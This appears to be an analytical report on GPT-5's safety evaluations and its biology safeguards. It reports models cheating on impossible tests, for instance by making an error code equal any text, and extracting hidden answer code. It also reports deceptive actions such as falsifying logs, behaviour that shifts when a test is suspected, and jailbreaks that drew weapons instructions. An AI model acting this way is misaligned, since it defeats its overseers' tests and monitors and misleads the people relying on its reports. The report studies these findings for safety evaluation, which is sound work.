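| AbstentionBench: unanswerable questions correctly declined | 53% | 44% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training and show by far the largest gains. AbstentionBench, which outside researchers built from questions with false premises, missing details or no possible answer, better indicates how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations. gpt-5-thinking improved by nine points on it but still failed to decline almost half of the questions.

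GPT-5 did no better than o3 on another kind of impossible task. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests for 349 real software problems so that they contradicted the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any model that passed had cheated. When the tests also contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of problems and o3 on 49%. In one case, GPT-5 wrote an error code that counted as equal to any text, so that two incompatible tests would both pass.

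The cheating rates fell sharply, to 9% of problems for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, when the researchers gave the models a way to end the task and flag it for a person. On a set of shorter programming puzzles, the strictest instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, while o3 still cheated on 33%. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because gaming a test is different from lying about it afterwards. They suggest that GPT-5 is much more likely to admit it can't complete a task when it has a clear way to do so.

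### What a 2.1% deception rate means

OpenAI also looked for deception in conversations representative of everyday use. A monitor read the models' chains of thought and flagged about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's answers and 4.8% of o3's. gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in only one category, in which it omitted citations it had been instructed to include, often because it had no relevant source.

OpenAI tested the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations. Its precision was 81%, meaning that 81% of the conversations it flagged were deceptive. Its recall was 84%, meaning that it flagged 84% of the deceptive ones. Precision may differ in everyday use because it depends on how common deception is in the conversations being monitored.

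OpenAI doesn't give the make-up of its test set. If the test set held 1,000 conversations, half of them deceptive, the monitor would catch 420 of the 500 deceptive ones. For 81% of its flags to be correct, it would also have to flag about 99 of the 500 honest ones, a false-alarm rate of about 20%. In everyday use the monitor flagged only 2.1% of all answers, including any false alarms, so its false-alarm rate there must have been far lower. Either deception was rare in the test set as well, or the honest conversations in it were unusually hard to judge. Without knowing which, nobody can say what share of the everyday flags were correct.

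If the monitor wrongly flagged only 1% of honest answers and still caught 84% of deceptive ones, nearly half of gpt-5-thinking's flags would be mistakes, and its true deception rate would be about 1.3%. OpenAI made the same point about detecting mental health emergencies, comparing it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

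The improvement over o3 is more reliable, because false alarms would raise both models' figures and hide part of the difference. Missed deception could account for the whole improvement, but only if the monitor were much worse at detecting deception in gpt-5-thinking. The monitor's recall would have to drop from 84% to about 37% on that model for the two models to be equally deceptive.

Such a drop is unlikely, because gpt-5-thinking was easier to monitor than o3 in the chain-of-thought tests that OpenAI published in 2026. Monitoring also generally worked better as reasoning got longer. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) offers some support from separate experiments. When a model needed written reasoning to use a hidden clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect the clue's use.

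### What Apollo Research and METR found

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, ran gpt-5-thinking through 26 evaluations with more than 4,600 samples. The model took deceptive actions in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3. Apollo designed the evaluations to provoke deception, so the rates should be higher than in normal use. The helpful-only version, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse, was deceptive in 28% of runs. Much of the released model's good behaviour therefore seems to depend on its safety training.

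In one evaluation, the model was under pressure to falsify a log, for instance to keep an aircraft in service, and the wording of its goal strongly affected how often it did. With a mild goal, the rate was 3.4%. When Apollo told the model that the goal was its only measure of success, the rate rose to 20.7%, and the model often cited that instruction as its justification.

Apollo also found gpt-5-thinking reasoning about what a "grader" wanted or what a typical evaluation looks like. Runs with deceptive actions contained less of this reasoning than other runs. One explanation is that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, in which case the 4% rate would understate how often it would deceive in similar real situations. But this is only a correlation. The least realistic scenarios may also have given the model the least reason to deceive. The model sometimes acted deceptively even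 after considering that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it couldn't easily tell whether honest behavior reflected a real preference for honesty or an attempt to pass the test.

METR focused mainly on what the model could do. The model's time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes refers to how long the tasks take a human, not how long the model can run. The result fitted the existing trend, and METR identified at least seven tasks that the model never completed because of real limits in its ability.

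This was one of METR's reasons for judging the dangers it studied unlikely. METR also used an automated monitor to review the reasoning from 789 runs and found no clear evidence that the model had deliberately underperformed, though it later reported that the monitor had detected many cases of cheating. Staff who read the reasoning themselves found that the model sometimes changed its approach to suit the kind of test it thought it was taking. It once correctly named METR and the exact task, but at other times it guessed wrong.

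METR thought a model could fake these results unnoticed only after a large and unexpected jump in ability. But testing just before launch comes too late for risks inside the company, so METR wants developers to assess those risks before or during training, or to leave a margin large enough to cover further development.

### Evaluation awareness since GPT-5

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied the same question with more realistic tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and three Claude models to act as research assistants in an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. An automated grader flagged possible sabotage in a few cases, but every one that human reviewers checked was a false alarm. The researchers concluded that none of the models had sabotaged the work.

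GPT-5 never mentioned that it might be in a test, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. This is weak evidence that GPT-5 was unaware of being tested, because the institute couldn't read its reasoning and the model wrote little else while using its tools. Apollo and METR had found signs of such awareness in GPT-5's reasoning.

Souly and colleagues also found that realistic surroundings only partly prevent models from recognising tests. The Claude models had trouble telling the institute's simulations from real use on everyday coding tasks, but they could still recognise the sabotage scenarios, often because these were so sensitive and high-stakes. If a model can recognise normal use, tests of rare and dangerous situations may always stand out.

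By 2026 cheating had also made it hard to measure what models could do. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with an upper limit of 11,400, when it excluded those attempts. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

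METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It said it could become more worried if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR argued that outside assessors would need deep access to a company's internal systems to rule that out, which ordinary pre-launch testing doesn't give them.

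## The precautionary High rating in biology: reasons, safeguards and objections

OpenAI rated gpt-5-thinking High in biology without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create a severe biological threat. This left the kind of margin METR recommends. OpenAI described the model as "on the cusp" of that ability and chose the rating mainly to prepare for later updates, which might be more capable.

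### From warning to rating

OpenAI had announced seven weeks earlier that it expected upcoming models to reach High. It conceded in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how people make biological weapons. It also said it would be unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. Fortune (2025) quoted Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who was less worried about entirely new threats than about people "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with".

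The first model OpenAI treated as High was ChatGPT agent, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported the rating in July. Biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for choosing High "even without definitive evidence of risk" and held up the decision as a model for other developers. Their praise was for ChatGPT agent, but OpenAI applied the same reasoning to GPT-5 in August.

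### What the tests measured

On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, every model OpenAI tested beat the median expert, who scored 22.1%. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty versions of published lab protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. A third test covered tacit knowledge, which people pick up in a lab and rarely write down. All the models beat the 63% scored by a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile, but o3, not GPT-5, scored highest.

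OpenAI built another test, TroubleshootingBench, from 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own labs, with three questions on each. The protocols aren't available online, so a model can't recall them. gpt-5-thinking had the highest score, one percentage point above o3, which is a lead of one or two answers out of 156.

SecureBio's outside evaluation also found the two models about equal:

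| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | not given |

SecureBio ran each test ten times, and scores typically varied by two or three points between runs, so most of these gaps mean little. The helpful-only versions of the two models were also close on longer tasks. For example, they scored 0.825 and 0.830 on a design exercise, and gpt-5-thinking did somewhat worse than o3 at automating lab work.

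On the pathogen test, the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking scored 42.9%, almost eleven percentage points below the ordinary version. Refusals were rare or absent on these tests, so they could have done little to lower the ordinary version's score. Perhaps the training that removed refusals also damaged some of the model's knowledge. If so, the helpful-only scores may understate what gpt-5-thinking could do on the longer tasks.

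### Why a similar model got a higher rating

In June, OpenAI said that o3 was below the High threshold. Two months later it treated gpt-5-thinking as High, although the two models had nearly the same biology scores. No test result explains the difference, and OpenAI doesn't claim that one does. The company had become more cautious about the possibility that it was wrong, and it had already had to build the necessary safeguards for ChatGPT agent. If it had rated gpt-5-thinking lower, a more widely used model would have had weaker safeguards than the agent.

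The same caution would have justified rating o3 High. The difference in ratings mattered less in practice than it appears, because OpenAI had already put early versions of the safeguards on o3.

A precautionary rating also makes the label less informative, because "High" can mean either that a model has crossed the threshold or that OpenAI can't rule it out. That seems acceptable if the alternative is to release a dangerous model while waiting for proof. But a reader who wants to know whether a model really could help a novice needs more information than the rating gives.

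The tests can't settle that question either, because they measure how well models answer questions and complete tasks, while the threshold is about what a novice could accomplish with the model's help, including physical work. In June, OpenAI said it was investing in lab studies of novices doing harmless substitute tasks, which would provide more direct evidence.

Experts disagree about how much the difficulty of the physical work protects people. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* cites sceptical scientists who say that making a viable virus takes specialised knowledge, equipment and repeated hands-on work. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, compared viruses to complex machines.

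RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues, on the contrary, that safety assessments give false comfort when they treat tacit knowledge as a major barrier. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and reports that three 2024 models, including GPT-4o, gave accurate instructions. If this is right, OpenAI's precaution came at least a year late. But success with an explosive is weak evidence about viruses, and accurate instructions don't show that a novice could follow them. The disagreement is a good reason for caution, since nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle it.

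### The safeguards in order

OpenAI sorts biological content into three groups, and its safeguards depend on the group. "Weaponization" covers help that has almost no legitimate use. "High risk dual use" covers help that would meaningfully assist someone in designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating agent. A vaccine researcher might also need this kind of help. "Low risk dual use" covers general explanations.

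1. **Model training.** OpenAI trained the models to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. Safe-completions allow a general answer to the latter.
2. **Topic classifier.** A fast model checks whether a conversation concerns biology and passes anything that does to the next stage.
3. **Reasoning monitor.** A slower model decides which of the three groups an answer belongs to and whether the user may see it. The two monitors check user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.
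4. **Account bans.** Automated systems and human reviewers look for people trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI bans them, tries to stop them returning under other accounts, and may inform the police in extreme cases.
5. **API identifiers.** GPT-5 was the first model treated as High that OpenAI offered to developers through the API. Developers can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole application. If it sees repeated harmful requests, it recommends the identifier and may revoke the access of developers who don't use it.
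6. **Trusted access.** OpenAI planned a less restricted version for vetted life-science and biodefence customers. It would answer dual-use questions in detail but still block weaponization.

The monitors cover all traffic to gpt-5-thinking, its pro setting and gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI doesn't list gpt-5-main, gpt-5-main-mini or gpt-5-thinking-nano among the models covered. Because the router chooses which model answers, it also affects which protections apply.

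### What the numbers imply

Biologists experienced in attacking models wrote difficult prompts for OpenAI. gpt-5-thinking's training prevented unsafe responses to 92.1% of them, compared with 82.9% for o3. In separate tests, the topic classifier identified 96% of the biology conversations, and the reasoning monitor identified 83.8% of the harmful content.

Suppose someone sends 1,000 such prompts and the layers fail independently. Training fails on 79. The topic classifier passes about 76 of those to the reasoning monitor, which blocks about 64. Roughly 15 harmful answers reach the user:

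0.079 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%

This is only an illustration, because the three figures come from different test sets. The reasoning monitor's set included attacks that had fooled an earlier version and borderline cases, so the monitor may do better on ordinary harmful requests. OpenAI also reused both monitors and their results from ChatGPT agent without retesting them for GPT-5, which may word its answers differently.

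The assumption of independence is unrealistic because attackers look for prompts that beat every layer at once, and a disguised request that gets past the model may well get past a monitor too. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt had a 1.5% chance of success, 100 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success. Winsome Marketing quotes OpenAI as saying that 99% or even "one in 100,000 performance" would not be sufficient, and a 1.5% failure rate falls short of both.

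OpenAI counters persistent attackers by banning their accounts. It expects an attacker to need weeks or months of probing, which should give reviewers time to notice. That argument is reasonable for someone who has to discover an attack alone, but weaker for someone who gets a working method from another person and needs only a few messages. For that case, OpenAI relies on paying people who report weaknesses and on fixing those weaknesses quickly.

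### Outside attempts to break them

Testers who had or were pursuing PhDs compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 on bioweapons questions and rated gpt-5-thinking safer 60% of the time. When they tried to extract as much information as possible from each model, they got similar results, though often slightly more information from o3.

In a third campaign, 19 biologists spent ten days attacking gpt-5-thinking through the API. They filed 46 reports of possible jailbreaks in about 380 hours of combined work. OpenAI judged that only three contained specific information of practical use for a weapon, and says its monitor would have blocked all three.

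Gray Swan's testers made 28,367 attempts and succeeded in 277, a rate of 0.98%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples, found that the monitor would have stopped 58, and attributed the other two to mistakes in its grading. The system blocked these testers every four messages on average, so an attacker would have had trouble making a hundred attempts from one account without being noticed.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 80 hours testing the API. It found several partial weaknesses but only one possible way past every layer of safeguards, and that method made the answers much worse.

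The UK AI Security Institute had more inside information than an ordinary attacker, including the monitors' design and their reasoning. It found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's training without making the model less capable. The monitor flagged the content they produced, but one method got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI said it was patching that method, and that anyone developing it would have triggered numerous flags and eventually a ban. The version of the system card with the April 2026 additions still describes the patch as under way.

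The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the model's biology skills and its safeguards. OpenAI published none of CAISI's findings, so readers can learn little from the center's involvement about how well the safeguards worked.

### Reports of dangerous answers

In October 2025 NBC News tested four OpenAI models (o4-mini, GPT-5-mini, oss-20b and oss-120b) with a jailbreak and got instructions for explosives, chemical weapons and biological agents. Abdullahi (2025) reports in *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* that the models "consistently agreed to help with extremely dangerous requests".

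The two oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without OpenAI's monitors or bans. GPT-5-mini matters most here because it is presumably the developers' version of gpt-5-thinking-mini, which the monitors cover. In OpenAI's own test, that model's safety training worked on 93.6% of the expert prompts, slightly more than gpt-5-thinking's. The two findings are compatible, because an average over many prompts can be high even if one prompt works repeatedly, and a monitor for biology wouldn't necessarily stop a request about explosives.

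More seriously, The Wall Street Journal reported on 25 July 2026 that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, relays OpenAI's statement that most of the questions concerned poisons. Some answers were simple enough for a high school student to follow, and specialists who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of them "deadly accurate".

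Not everyone who asked got such answers. 이 (2026) notes in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다* that the exact number is undisclosed and that it is unclear whether the users were planning attacks or testing ChatGPT. One user reportedly suggested using a toxic substance against relatives.

OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't tell the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers cases to the police when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. It also said that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information.

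The suspensions support OpenAI's claim that it can detect misuse, but a user banned after getting a useful answer still has that answer. How much the report damages the case for the safeguards depends on which answers were accurate. A working recipe for poisoning a family would be a grave failure, though the harm would be far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A usable guide to spreading a pathogen would contradict OpenAI's central claim that users can't cause severe harm while the safeguards are in place.

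### The reported downgrade and later ratings

The Journal also reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, even though employees had kept finding problematic answers after release. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* repeats this but doesn't specify which rating OpenAI lowered or for which GPT-5 models. OpenAI's reply, as Pearl reports it, doesn't address this.

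OpenAI's public rating of gpt-5-thinking doesn't appear to have changed. The system card still had the High rating after the April 2026 update, and ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' web pages, recorded the same precautionary wording on OpenAI's page for the card in September 2026. The Journal's sources may have meant an internal rating or the rating of another GPT-5 model. No public evidence establishes that OpenAI privately lowered the rating of gpt-5-thinking and relaxed its safeguards, but if it did, the public card has been misleading since then.

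OpenAI kept the High rating for newer models. In August 2026, it treated updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in biology and cybersecurity and gave them the safeguards described in the earlier GPT-5.6 system card.

### The cost to legitimate biologists

According to The Decoder, OpenAI executives told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often, because refusals could block health researchers. Excessive refusal is a real problem, although the pressure to reduce it sounds bad beside reports of poison recipes. OpenAI set its monitors to catch as much dangerous content as possible, which also causes more false alarms. In the reasoning monitor's test, 35% of the content it flagged was acceptable. That test used difficult cases, and the share could be higher in ordinary use, where far fewer biology questions are dangerous. In the grey areas of its policy, OpenAI considers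 excessive refusal more likely than dangerous content getting through.

Better monitors can solve only part of this. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, told NBC News that it is hard for a chatbot to distinguish a student writing about how viruses spread in a subway car from a terrorist planning an attack, because both might ask for exactly the same information (reprinted in Nasni Consultants, 2025).

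OpenAI addresses the problem with trusted access, which it later made the first of five pillars in its biodefence plan. Safe-completions were supposed to make the model rely less on guesses about who is asking. Trusted access makes the user's identity matter again, but OpenAI has better evidence than the wording of a prompt because it checks an applicant's intended use, biosafety and security before granting access. A biologist without an approved institution would still get the cautious version.
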